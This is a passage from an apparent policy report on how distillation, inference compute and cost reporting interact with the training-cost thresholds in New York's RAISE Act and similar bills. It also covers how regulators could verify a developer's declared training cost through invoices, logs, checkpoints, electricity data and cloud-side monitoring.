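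### How a student learns from a teacher

For language models, distillation commonly works like this:

1. The developer gives the teacher a large number of prompts, such as maths problems or requests for computer code.
2. The teacher writes an answer to each one, often with its working, and the developer throws out the bad answers.
3. The developer trains the student to predict the teacher's answers one token at a time, until it answers new prompts much as the teacher would.

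Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, explains that distillation traditionally meant training a student model on the probabilities a teacher model assigned to all possible outputs, not just on the correct answer. The term now also covers a teacher grading the student's own attempts during reinforcement learning.

The student costs less to train mainly because it is smaller. Training takes about six operations per token for each weight, so a student with a tenth of the teacher's weights, trained on half as many tokens, needs a twentieth of the operations. If the teacher cost $140 million to train, the student costs $7 million. Ordinary training at that price would usually produce a much weaker model, but the student learns from the teacher's answers, which are cleaner and more useful examples than most internet text.

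Generating the teacher's answers also costs money. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per weight. A teacher ten times the student's size uses more than three times as much computing to generate a token as the student uses to train on it. If the teacher generated all of the student's training text, that would cost about $23 million at the same utilization. New York's 2025 text counted only computing used in the "final training run", so it probably left out the $23 million if the teacher finished generating the text before that run began.

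The teacher model usually generates only part of the training text. Helen Toner, who heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, told senators in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that distillation can't copy a model wholesale. It lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of training, but the developer still has to do the rest.

### New York's distillation rule

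Under the version of the RAISE Act that passed in 2025, as printed by the New York State Senate, a student counted as a frontier model if it met five conditions:

- The developer used a "supervised learning technique", which means training on examples that come with the desired output.
- The teacher was itself a frontier model under the main definition, with more than 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million.
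- The student was smaller than the teacher.
- The student had "similar or equivalent capabilities".
- The student's compute cost was more than $5 million.

The second condition makes the student's status depend on the teacher's training cost. A $7 million student is not a frontier model if its teacher cost $98 million, however capable the student is, but the same student is one if the teacher cost $102 million. The status of every student trained from a teacher would therefore depend on how a dispute over the teacher's price per chip-hour was resolved, and the teacher may have been trained years earlier by another company.

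That condition also limits the rule to one generation of distillation. A student that meets all five conditions is a frontier model, but not under the main definition, so a second student trained only on the first student's answers falls outside the rule. The state could argue that the second developer had indirectly distilled the original teacher, but the text doesn't mention indirect distillation.

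A student as large as its teacher fails the third condition, but training a full-sized student on half as many tokens would cost $70 million instead of $7 million, so the developer would lose most of the saving. However, the act doesn't define "smaller". Some models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which makes them cheap to train for their size. A student of this kind could have more total weights than its teacher and still need far less computing, so its developer could argue that the student was the larger model.

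Reinforcement learning scored by a teacher probably falls outside the rule too. The student writes its own answers and the teacher only grades them, so the student has no desired output to learn from, and textbooks treat this as a separate kind of learning. But developers often train a student on the teacher's answers before using reinforcement learning, and that first stage could be enough to bring the student within the rule.

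The wording covers the use of a larger model's output whoever owns that model, so it also covers answers bought from another company. The buyer can see the answers and the invoice, but not how many operations the teacher's training took or what it cost, so a developer could honestly not know whether its own student is a frontier model. The fee for the answers also wouldn't count toward the $5 million, since it doesn't pay for computing in the student's final run.

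A student model that learned only partly from a teacher is the hardest case. Suppose a developer spends $60 million pretraining a model on ordinary text and another $2 million training it on a teacher's answers. The act sets no minimum share for distillation, so it's unclear whether distillation "produced" this model. If it did, it's also unclear which cost to compare with the $5 million threshold. In *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), law firm counsel John Eden describes the test as the compute cost of the distillation technique, which is $2 million here. But the act refers to the compute cost "for such model", which could mean $62 million, or $2 million if the last stage is the "final training run".

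The act also doesn't say how to judge whether a student model's capabilities are similar to its teacher's. A student might write code as well as its teacher but know far less biology. Given the act's purpose, a court might look mainly at abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, but the definition doesn't require that.

### Would it have caught small companies?

Critics of the bill said the $5 million figure would subject startups to its rules. The American Innovators Network's *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, a campaign page asking the governor to veto the bill, warned that distilled models were "sweeping in a broader swath of the ecosystem". Eden called the rule a trap and gave the example of a startup with $30 million in capital that spends $5 million on distillation and then has to write safety protocols meant for much bigger companies.

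The startup would have had no such duty, because it hadn't spent $100 million in total on training frontier models. Eden describes a different version, which combines the distillation rule from the 2025 text with the $500 million revenue test that replaced the spending test. The startup isn't a large developer under that version either, because its revenue is far below $500 million.

Encode, an advocacy group that supported the bill, told the critics that the bill completely exempted small startups, as well as smaller developers that modify other companies' frontier models. Zvi, the blogger who wrote about SB 1047 as thezvi, said that none of New York's 9,000 AI startups would have to do anything. Zvi also used o3-pro, an OpenAI model, to estimate how many distilled models already cost more than $5 million and matched their teachers. The estimate was probably none, with perhaps six companies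 besides the main frontier developers passing $5 million by 2029, though a chatbot's guess isn't much evidence.

The critics do have a narrower point, because each student model that cost more than $5 million counted toward New York's lifetime total. A company that trained three $7 million students a year would have spent $105 million on frontier models after five years, and would have become a large developer even though none of its models cost more than $7 million. Without the distillation rule, its total would have stayed at zero. But a company that can spend $21 million a year on final training runs alone isn't a typical startup.

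The $5 million floor in the distillation rule protected fewer companies than some readers thought. An earlier print from the New York State Senate treated any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model, and put the $5 million figure in the definition of a large developer instead. Money spent on specialized models would count only if they were frontier models. If a hedge fund had spent $100 million on specialized models that were not, and an intern distilled somebody's frontier model for a few hundred dollars, the fund's total would have been a few hundred dollars. A commenter on Zvi's post had worried that the act could reach such a fund without the floor in the distillation rule.

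### The hidden teacher

The main argument for a distillation rule is that developers could otherwise get around the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer that trains a teacher model above the threshold, never releases it, and sells a student model below the threshold. They call the unreleased teacher an "incognito" model.

Suppose a New York developer did this with the $140 million teacher and the $7 million student. The teacher alone makes the company a large developer. But the act's main duties apply before a company deploys a frontier model, and the act prohibits deploying one that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The distillation rule makes the student a frontier model, so both requirements apply to it. Without that rule, the developer could sell the student without meeting either requirement for it.

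The state might also have been able to apply the law to the teacher model. The 2025 text counted internal use as deployment, except for purposes such as training or developing "the frontier model". Using the teacher to generate training data for a different model doesn't obviously fit that exception. On a strict reading, the developer would have needed a safety protocol before the teacher generated any of that data. The protocol also had to describe how the developer tests whether the model could help create another frontier model in a way that increases the risk.

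The rule did much less to limit copying by outsiders. Another company that spent $7 million training a student model on the teacher's answers, and had no other frontier models, had the same $100 million exemption as Eden's startup. So the rule mainly affected companies that were already large developers, by extending their duties to their smaller models. Critics who feared for startups and people who hoped to stop every bypass both overlook this.

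The $7 million student is not a frontier model under the New York State Senate's amended text, which has no distillation rule. Training it took about 5 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of the threshold. The total includes operations used for later changes to "a preceding foundation model", but a student trained from scratch on a teacher's answers isn't a changed version of the teacher. The result might differ if the developer made the student by cutting down the teacher's network and retraining it.

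The hidden teacher would still be a frontier model. If its developer has more than $500 million in revenue, it must publish a framework that covers risks from using its models internally, and send the state regular summaries of any assessments of those risks. A developer with less revenue has neither duty. Before the amendment, Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* objected to the revenue test for this reason, noting that some developers have built powerful models but don't yet earn much. California's SB 53 never had a distillation clause, as Gluck's comparison notes.

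### How much distillation saves

In early 2025, Pistillo and Villalobos estimated a tenfold saving from reusing an existing model. Their estimate covers distillation and two reinforcement learning techniques, kickstarting and reincarnation. In kickstarting, a trained model guides a new one, which can go on to surpass it. In reincarnation, a developer uses earlier trained models to train a new one faster. The studies Pistillo and Villalobos cite measured rather different things.

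| Technique and study | Reported result | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation, MiniLLM | 60 percent less compute | Student's training compute for equal performance |
| Distillation, TinyBERT | 7.5 times smaller | Size of the student, not its training cost |
| Distillation, MiniMA | 50 times less compute | Training compute, with no comparison of performance |
| Kickstarting | 9.58 times fewer steps | Training steps to match a model trained from scratch |
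| Reincarnation | 10 to 15 times less compute | Compute to match the earlier model |
| Reincarnation | 2 to 5 times less compute | Compute to surpass the earlier model |

Only the first distillation result compares training compute at equal performance, and its 60 percent saving is a factor of 2.5. The tenfold figure for distillation rests mostly on students being up to ten times smaller than their teachers, which Pistillo and Villalobos assume means ten times less compute. They also acknowledge that the experiments weren't designed to measure such savings. Tenfold is therefore better read as a rough upper figure than as a typical one, and it leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

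They propose that a law either cover every student model whose teacher cost more than the threshold, or divide the threshold by the expected saving whenever a developer reuses a model. In the second case, a tenfold saving would lower a $100 million threshold to $10 million. New York's rule was closer to the first remedy, with a floor at a twentieth of the main threshold. The second remedy would also cover some students of a $98 million teacher, which New York's rule did not. But it would apply to many reused models that aren't especially capable, because it assumes that every developer gets the full saving.

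### Reports of large-scale copying

During 2026, American developers reported that competitors were distilling their models without permission. Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese companies had generated over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it told US lawmakers that operators linked to Alibaba had generated about 29 million more through 25,000 fake accounts (Ingham, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of "illicitly" extracting its Claude AI*, 2026). According to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a September news report, a single campaign reached 151 million exchanges.

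Even this many exchanges would add very little to a student's training cost. If each of the 151 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 302 billion tokens. Training a student with 100 billion weights on all of them would take about 1.8 × 10^23 operations and cost roughly $250,000 at $2 per chip-hour. At 20,000 tokens per exchange, the cost would be $2.5 million. A regulator that looked only at the training bill could easily overlook the copying.

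The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much money the copying saved. Sokhansanj notes that Anthropic attributed only 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, against 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax, yet DeepSeek's models are among China's most powerful. Toner thinks distillation gives Chinese developers at least some benefit but is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. In September, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) found that neither the agencies' disclosures nor Anthropic's measured the role of distillation in China's wider AI sector.

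Developers can make this kind of copying harder. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers collected by around 90 to 99 percent. These methods don't stop a developer from distilling its own hidden teacher, since it controls access to both models.

### Spending more computing on each answer

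Developers can also get better results from a cheaply trained model by using more computing power each time it answers (inference compute). The model might work through a problem for longer, or try it a thousand times while a program picks the best attempt.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per answer can make up for about 100 times less training compute. Performance generally stops improving after that. Maths and coding are exceptions, perhaps because a program can often check which attempts are right. In those areas, using 100,000 to a million times the usual compute per answer can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute. The estimates come from a 2023 analysis that predates models trained specifically to reason at length, so they may not fit current models well.

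On the general estimate, a developer could train a model for $1.4 million instead of $140 million and get similar results by using extra computing later. None of the cost thresholds in the New York, California and Michigan texts would count that computing, because it happens after training.

The saving disappears if many people use the model. Suppose the cheap model normally answers for 1 cent, so an answer that uses 100 to 1,000 times the computing costs $1 to $10. The expensive model would answer for about 10 cents, since it has roughly ten times as many weights. The extra cost per answer would use up the $138.6 million saved on training after 14 million to 154 million answers. A popular chatbot could reach that within days. But a company that wanted answers to a few thousand difficult research questions would keep nearly all of the saving.

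Pistillo and Villalobos recommend converting unusually high inference compute into an equivalent amount of training compute and adding it to the total. This would be difficult to apply, as they partly acknowledge. The conversion differs by task, and hundreds of models are large enough to matter for maths and coding. It could also make a developer's legal status depend on how long its customers choose to run the model.

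A developer can combine the two methods by having a model try each problem a thousand times, keeping the best answers, and training the same model on them. The model then gives some of those better answers on the first try. New York's distillation rule wouldn't have applied, because the teacher and the student are the same size.

### Ordinary engineering and avoidance

Companies mostly distill models for reasons unrelated to the law. Toner notes that Google distills its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models because customers want speed and low prices. Elon Musk testified in 2026 that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that AI companies generally do this to each other. A regulator therefore can't treat distillation alone as a sign that a company is trying to avoid the law.

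The White House distinguishes acceptable from unacceptable distillation, but for a different purpose. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that the administration regards small-scale or authorized distillation as normal, and industrial-scale distillation through fraudulent accounts or in breach of a company's terms as theft. The distinction depends on how a developer got access to the teacher, so distilling one's own hidden teacher is acceptable even if the only aim is to stay below a threshold.

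Keeping the teacher model private doesn't prove that the developer is trying to avoid the threshold either. The model may be too expensive to offer to customers, or the developer may think it too dangerous to release.

Better evidence would be a step that raises the developer's costs or makes the model worse, and has no benefit except its legal effect. Suppose a developer could train its student directly from the $140 million teacher, but instead uses the teacher to train an intermediate model, which then trains the student. The extra stage costs more and will probably make the student worse. If the developer's own tests showed no technical advantage, the most likely explanation would be that it added the stage because New York's rule stops after one generation.

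## How a regulator could check a reported cost

Suppose a developer calculates that a model cost $90 million to train, just under a $100 million threshold. A regulator that doubts the figure has to check the training runs behind it and find out whether the developer left any out. Erben and colleagues treat these as separate problems. The regulator can check a declared run by asking for records and seeing whether they agree, but it has to learn that an undeclared run happened before it can check it.

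Under New York's 2025 text, a developer that judged itself to be below the threshold would have filed nothing. In most cases near the threshold, the regulator would therefore have had to ask for a figure before it could check one.

### Invoices, logs and staff

A cloud company's invoice shows how many chip-hours the developer bought, on which chips and at what price. Both companies keep a copy, so an auditor can compare the two copies. But the invoice doesn't show what the chips were used for. A developer that reserves 10,000 chips for six months pays for about 44 million chip-hours whether it trains one model on them, trains five, or leaves them idle. A developer that owns its chips has purchase records and electricity bills instead, and it may record the same job as research or as product development, depending on which team ran it.

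The scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, keeps better records of use. Its logs show the number of chips and the running time for each job, which is all an auditor needs to calculate chip-hours. But if the developer owns the cluster, only it has these logs, and its engineers can name jobs however they like. The logs are also enormous. Erben and colleagues note that a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure roughly every 30 minutes, and suggest that regulators accept averages instead of a log for every chip. That is sensible, but an auditor working from averages can easily miss 5 percent of the hours, which is $5 million on a $100 million run.

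A regulator could check the logs against billing records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies calculate the total operations in each customer's jobs and compare the jobs' running time with the chip-hours billed. The proposal concerns export controls, but a regulator checking training costs could use the same comparison.

An auditor can also check the use of the whole cluster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes compute accounting, which compares what the chips are known to have done with the most they could have done. Suppose a developer owns 20,000 H100s, which provide about 175 million chip-hours a year. Its records show 45 million for the declared run, 95 million for serving customers, and 15 million when chips were idle or broken. That leaves 20 million chip-hours unaccounted for, worth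 $40 million at $2 each. The developer should be able to explain a gap that large, though it doesn't prove that the model was trained for longer than declared.

A regulator would also need to check the hours reported as serving customers. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer that claims to use 80 percent of its data centre for serving customers and 20 percent for training, when the entire facility is training one model. On the 20,000-chip cluster, a developer making that false claim would report $70 million for training that cost up to $350 million.

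Staff can often explain what the files leave unclear, such as why an engineer labelled a two-month job an experiment. Erben and colleagues propose protecting whistleblowers at both AI developers and cloud companies. But an engineer may know about only one part of a run and not know what the company paid for its chips. A former employee may misremember or hold a grudge. Testimony is probably most useful for helping an auditor decide which records to request.

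### A cross-check on the $90 million

A developer's records can each look reasonable and still not fit together. Suppose this developer declares 45 million H100-hours at $2 each, which gives the $90 million. It also discloses that the model has 250 billion active parameters (the weights it uses for each token) and that it trained on 80 trillion tokens. An auditor can compare the two sets of figures as follows:

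1. By the rule of six operations per active parameter per token, the run took 6 × 250 billion × 80 trillion, or 1.2 × 10^26, operations.
2. At its 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations a second, an H100 can perform about 3.56 × 10^18 operations an hour. In 45 million hours, the most it could do is 1.6 × 10^26.
3. The run therefore used about 75 percent of the chips' 16-bit peak.
4. The 8-bit peak is twice as high, so the same run used only about 37 percent of that.

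Utilization in language model training is typically between 20 and 60 percent, according to Erben and colleagues, so 75 percent is implausibly high and 37 percent is ordinary. The auditor has to find out which arithmetic the developer used before judging whether the declared cost is believable. In 16-bit arithmetic, the run would have cost about $112 million even at 60 percent utilization, and $169 million at 40 percent.

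The developer may also have used both kinds of arithmetic. If utilization was 40 percent throughout, 45 million chip-hours are enough for the run only if about 93 percent of the operations were in 8-bit. If the operations were split evenly between the two, the run takes 63 million chip-hours and costs $126 million. Proof that the developer used some 8-bit arithmetic therefore doesn't confirm the reported cost.

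When jobs in different formats share a chip, Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the smallest format. This is cautious when converting chip-hours into operations, because it gives the highest operation count. But this auditor is converting operations into chip-hours, so the same assumption gives the lowest cost.

The training code and settings should show which format the developer used for each part of the run. The auditor can confirm this from the training speed. The declared figures imply that each chip processed about 494 tokens a second, whereas 16-bit arithmetic at 60 percent utilization would allow only about 396. A developer would normally have logged this speed because slow training costs it money.

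The calculation can undercount the work the chips did. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the six-operations formula gave a figure about 6 percent below a more detailed count. Chips also often repeat calculations to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives an example in which this raises the actual work to 1.5 times the formula's figure. If that happened here, the chips would have had to run at 112 percent of their 16-bit peak, which is impossible. Both corrections make the 16-bit explanation less believable.

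False inputs are a bigger problem. If the developer had reported 60 trillion tokens instead of 80 trillion, the implied 16-bit utilization would have been 56 percent, within the normal range. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing estimates can't detect fraudulent reporting. An auditor would have to check the token count, for instance against the number of training steps and the amount of data in each.

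They also set a very loose standard for suspicion. They consider a gap of more than a factor of ten between two estimates of a run's operations to be evidence of non-compliance, and they accept that honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. If the auditor assumed 16-bit arithmetic and 40 percent utilization, the declared chip-hours would imply 6.4 × 10^25 operations. The model's size and data imply 1.2 × 10^26, only 1.9 times as much, so the developer would pass.

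The difference between the estimates is more useful to the auditor than their average, which could hide the problem. Erben and colleagues recommend using the harmonic mean, a kind of average that leans toward the smaller number. Here it is about 8.4 × 10^25, which would put the model below the 10^26 threshold.

### Re-running part of the training

Checkpoints saved during training can also be evidence that a run happened as described. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a method in which the developer keeps its checkpoints, settings and the order of its training data. An auditor loads a checkpoint, repeats the recorded steps, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so the auditor repeats only selected segments.

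*SciCheck* (2026) makes the selection harder to game. The developer publishes a digital fingerprint of its checkpoints before a random draw determines which segments the auditor repeats. The repeat matches the original, apart from tiny rounding differences, if the developer really computed the segment, but not if the developer invented it.

If a tenth of the segments are false, checking 20 at random will find at least one false segment about 88 percent of the time. For a $90 million run with 1,000 equal segments, repeating 20 would cost about $1.8 million. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi et al., 2023) adds cheaper tests that an auditor can apply to every segment, such as looking for odd jumps in the model's error. Shavit warns that researchers have found ways to fool an early version of the re-running method, so passing it isn't conclusive.

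Repeating a segment of the training run can also help the auditor work out what arithmetic the developer used, by showing which number format reproduces the recorded weights and how fast it runs. The speed would be only a rough guide, because a small group of chips may work more efficiently than the thousands the developer used.

With a cost threshold, developers have more reason to leave work out than to invent it. A developer could provide accurate records of 45 million chip-hours but omit an earlier stage of training. The auditor should therefore check that the weights in the first checkpoint are random, as a new model's normally are. If the model can already perform tasks at that point, its weights came from earlier training, which also cost money. Even a complete set of checkpoints for the finished model won't reveal discarded versions, small experiments or the computing used to generate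 training data.

### Electricity

Power use is one of the few measurements an auditor can get without relying on the developer. The utility has the electricity bills, and if another company owns the data centre, it may have more detailed readings. To convert energy into chip-hours, the auditor needs to know how much power each chip uses. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) puts this at about 1 kilowatt for an H100, including its share of the server's power, plus another 30 to 110 percent for cooling.

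Suppose the building used 80 million kilowatt-hours during the run. At 1.3 to 2.1 kilowatts per chip, that is 38 million to 62 million chip-hours, or $76 million to $123 million at $2 an hour. The bill is consistent with the declared $90 million, but also with a cost well above the threshold. A separate meter for the cooling would narrow the range considerably. Even without one, the auditor could rule out 16-bit training at 40 percent utilization, which would have taken 84 million chip-hours and at least 110 million kilowatt-hours.

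The electricity bill also covers everything else in the building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows how a meter might distinguish training from serving customers. In ordinary large-scale training, all the chips calculate and then exchange results in a cycle that repeats about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls regularly. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs in five-minute recordings, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

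They also simulated operators trying to hide the rhythm. The most effective disguise still failed within a day in 87 percent of runs, and in a small training experiment it required 93 percent more computing to reach the same result. If that held for large models, hiding a $110 million run would add about $100 million to its cost, which a developer seems unlikely to pay to avoid publishing a safety plan.

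Kimpson and colleagues caution that they had no measurements from a real data centre, and that other regular workloads can look like training. Their method also doesn't show how large a run was. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same three researchers, addresses that question by deriving an upper limit on hidden computing from power readings. They conclude that the limit is weak if the operator is trying to make the readings misleading.

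Sensors inside the chips give more detail, but the operator controls the software that reads them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) therefore tested a probe that the auditor would own and attach to a chip's power cable, in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. Kimpson and colleagues report that the probe distinguished training from other work with 97 percent accuracy, but it too does not measure what the work cost.

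### Why outside estimates can't settle a close case

Researchers often estimate training costs without access to a developer's records. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman, Fattorini and colleagues, 2024) calculates how far off such estimates might be. The table applies the paper's 90 percent ranges to a central estimate of $90 million. TPUs, Google's own AI chips, are harder to price.

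| Cost estimated | 90 percent range | Applied to $90 million |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the hardware, GPUs | 0.5 to 2 times | $45 million to $180 million |
| Buying the hardware, TPUs | 0.2 to 4 times | $18 million to $360 million |
| The run's share of hardware cost plus energy, GPUs | 0.3 to 4 times | $27 million to $360 million |
| The run's share of hardware cost plus energy, TPUs | 0.2 to 5 times | $18 million to $450 million |

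Using the third row, an estimate would have to exceed $333 million for its whole range to be above a $100 million threshold, and be under $25 million for its whole range to be below it. An estimate between those figures leaves doubt about whether the true cost crossed the threshold.

The New York and California texts both used market prices for computing, so none of these costs is quite what they counted. Using a market price removes uncertainty about the hardware's cost, but not about how long the developer used it. Cottier and colleagues considered their chip-hour estimates accurate only to within a factor of three. At a fixed price of $2 per chip-hour, an estimate of 45 million chip-hours could mean a cost of anywhere from $30 million to $270 million.

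As another outside check, Erben and colleagues suggest inferring how much computing went into a model from how well it performs. An unusually capable model with a low declared cost might deserve a closer look. But distillation makes this check unreliable. A $7 million student model that learned from a $140 million teacher could seem far more expensive than it was, even if its developer had reported nothing false.

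A regulator could still use these estimates to choose which developers to question. But an outsider's estimate of $130 million would be weak grounds for penalizing a developer that declared $90 million.

### Training jobs split among cloud accounts

Some undeclared runs may take place at well-known cloud companies, in parts that each look too small to report. This is called compute structuring, after the practice of splitting up bank transactions to avoid reporting rules. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that cloud companies could detect it under five assumptions:

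- Fewer than ten cloud companies can host the training of a frontier model.
- They can measure each job's computing and data traffic without reading the customer's code or data.
- They verify who their customers are.
- They report large jobs to each other or to a central regulator.
- A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months.

The method measures each job's total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the connections between machines. It classifies a job as training if it reaches the limits for all three, and as potential training if it reaches only one or two. The limit on total operations for a single job could be 10^24, a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold, to detect jobs that are parts of a larger run.

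The system then adds up each customer's flagged jobs if they ran one after another, or if they ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If the total operations or the combined speed is too high, somebody inspects the customer. If a developer divided the 1.2 × 10^26-operation run into ten equal jobs, each would use 1.2 × 10^25 operations, well below 10^26, but the system would flag all ten and add them together.

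Using much smaller jobs wouldn't necessarily help, because of the limit on speed. Seferis and Fist would set that limit so low that training a frontier model below it would take three or four years. For 10^26 operations, that means roughly 2,000 to 2,700 H100s at 40 percent utilization. They also argue that disguising a job has limited value, because a developer can add fake activity but can't remove the computing that training needs.

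The paper supports these claims by reasoning through possible cases, not by testing the method on real cloud data. Existing public datasets of cloud jobs don't resemble frontier training. The broad definition of potential training would also flag large scientific simulations, but the paper treats these false alarms as acceptable because few customers run jobs that big.

The fourth assumption is the hardest to satisfy, since cloud companies don't generally pool this information and an international system would need agreement among governments. Seferis and Fist also note that the method could fail if the parts of a model can train almost independently, with very little data passing between them.

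The method also doesn't cover developers that train on their own chips. If two companies share a run, the system adds their jobs together only if it is set to treat them as one customer, which again raises the question of who is acting in concert. Because the method measures operations rather than dollars, cloud companies checking a cost threshold would have to add up chip-hours and apply the law's price. That shouldn't be difficult, because they already bill by the hour.

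### Training spread across many sites

A developer usually trains a large model in one place because the chips constantly exchange data. Newer methods let groups of chips work longer between exchanges, so a developer could spread the training over many locations. Soon after the governor vetoed SB 1047, Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* pointed out that a developer might have escaped the bill's customer-identification rule by splitting the training so that each data centre stayed below the rule's limit.

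Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated a more extreme case in which every site is too small to fall under any proposed registration rule, and concluded that such a network could exceed the operation thresholds in EU and California law. But it would be very inefficient at the largest scale, requiring about $3.8 billion of hardware to reach 10^26 operations. No developer would spend that much to avoid a $100 million threshold. The estimate is uncertain because the largest published run of this kind used only about 1/200 as many operations.

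Rahman expects monitoring internet traffic to detect little, because the traffic is encrypted and its volume needn't be unusual. That makes one of Seferis and Fist's signals, the data passed between jobs, less useful. Rahman has more confidence in chip registries, whistleblowers, inspections and financial auditing. A developer with hundreds of sites has to buy more chips, rent more buildings and employ more people, all of which leave records or witnesses. A regulator enforcing a cost threshold would want the purchase records anyway.

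If the developer declares a distributed run, the auditor can use the same methods as for a single site, but needs logs from every site. An estimate based on the finished model's performance would tend to be too low, because distributed training needs more computation to produce an equally good model.

### Sites that nobody has reported

A regulator could also search for computing facilities it doesn't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts. A $100 million run at $2 per chip-hour takes 50 million chip-hours. Completing it in a year would require about 5,700 H100s, which would draw around 9 megawatts with Parshall's middle estimate for cooling. Finishing in six months would require about 18 megawatts. A run near the threshold could therefore use a data centre either above or below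 the size that satellites reliably detect.

Parshall proposes looking for smaller sites in electricity data. Even 16 H100s with cooling use about as much power as 20 American households, and they use it day and night, which few commercial buildings do. A site would be much harder to find if it shared a meter with a factory that uses far more power. Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025) add in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that suppliers of data centre equipment may have records of unreported sites.

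These searches were designed for international agreements that restrict AI training, and most would be excessive for a state law that requires a safety plan. A regulator would do better to start with chip owners it can identify. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI dataset that traces 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The regulator could then ask those companies what the chips were used for, since ownership data doesn't show this.

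Reporting rules that cover only very large clusters would miss many relevant facilities. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, applied to clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second. Reaching that speed in 16-bit arithmetic takes about 101,000 H100s, nearly 18 times as many as a year-long $100 million training run needs.

### Which methods leave the price open

Most of these methods were designed for thresholds measured in computing operations. They can help confirm how much computing a developer did, but the training cost also depends on the price of that computing and on which activities the law counts.

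| Evidence | Amount of computing | Price | Which activities to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices and ledgers | Chip-hours bought | What the developer paid | Partly, if the ledger separates projects |
| Scheduler logs | Chip-hours used | No | Partly, if the job labels are accurate |
| Model size and training data | Operations in the declared run | No | No |
| Electricity | Rough chip-hours for the building | No | No |
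| Checkpoints | Operations in the recorded stages | No | Only whether an earlier stage is missing |
| Staff testimony | Sometimes | Sometimes | Often the best explanation |

Better hardware would do little to help a regulator check a reported cost. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes secure processors that would attach a "receipt" to every intermediate result. An auditor could trace the receipts back to the model's random starting weights and add up all the operations that went into the model. This would largely settle the operation count and might reveal a stage that the developer left out, but it wouldn't show the dollar value of an hour on those chips.

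Erben and colleagues consider dollar thresholds feasible, but harder to apply than operation thresholds and with little advantage.

Suppose the auditor has confirmed the technical facts of the $90 million run, which took 45 million H100-hours, almost all in 8-bit arithmetic. The cost is under $100 million only if the law's price is below about $2.22 an hour. At the October rental index of $2.74, it would be $123 million. The logs show another 8 million chip-hours that the developer used to write training data. If the law counts those, the cost is $106 million even at $2 an hour. To decide the case, the auditor needs the date training began, the market prices for that date, and the developer's written reasons for leaving out the 8 million hours.

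## Record, disclosure and audit rules that make checking feasible

SB 1047, the 2025 RAISE Act and Michigan's HB 4668 all make developers keep records of their safety plans and tests, but not the cost records that would settle the $90 million case. These duties also apply only to developers that are already covered.

### Duties that begin above the threshold

The laws are circular because a developer decides for itself whether it is above the threshold, and the duties that could help someone check that decision apply only to developers above it.

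SB 1047, in AGORA's copy, required the developer of a covered model to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and to send the attorney general an annual statement signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. A developer that put its training cost at $97 million would have had no covered model, so neither requirement would have applied.

The duties in the three texts also have little to do with cost:

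| Text | Who has the duties | What the yearly audit examines | What the developer must not misstate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Developer of a covered model | Compliance with the bill's safety duties | Its safety protocol |
| RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | Large developer | No audit | Documents the act requires |
| HB 4668 | Large developer | Compliance with its own protocol, and with the rules on truthfulness and redaction | Documents the bill requires |

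SB 1047's audit covers the section containing the safety duties, but the definition with the $100 million test is in a different section. The Michigan bill directs the auditor to look for false statements, but only in documents the bill requires, which don't include a cost calculation. The ban on false statements in the 2025 New York text has the same limit.

A developer that gets its figure wrong can still be penalized. If its model cost $104 million by the law's method, it has failed to publish a required safety protocol and probably breached several other duties. In New York, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $10 million. But the attorney general would first have had to suspect that the figure was wrong, and then show that the developer's assessment was unreasonable.

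The problem is smaller for a company that already has one covered model, because its auditor can at least ask why a second, similar model has no safety protocol. The problem is worst for a company whose most expensive model is close to the threshold, where the cost figure also matters most.

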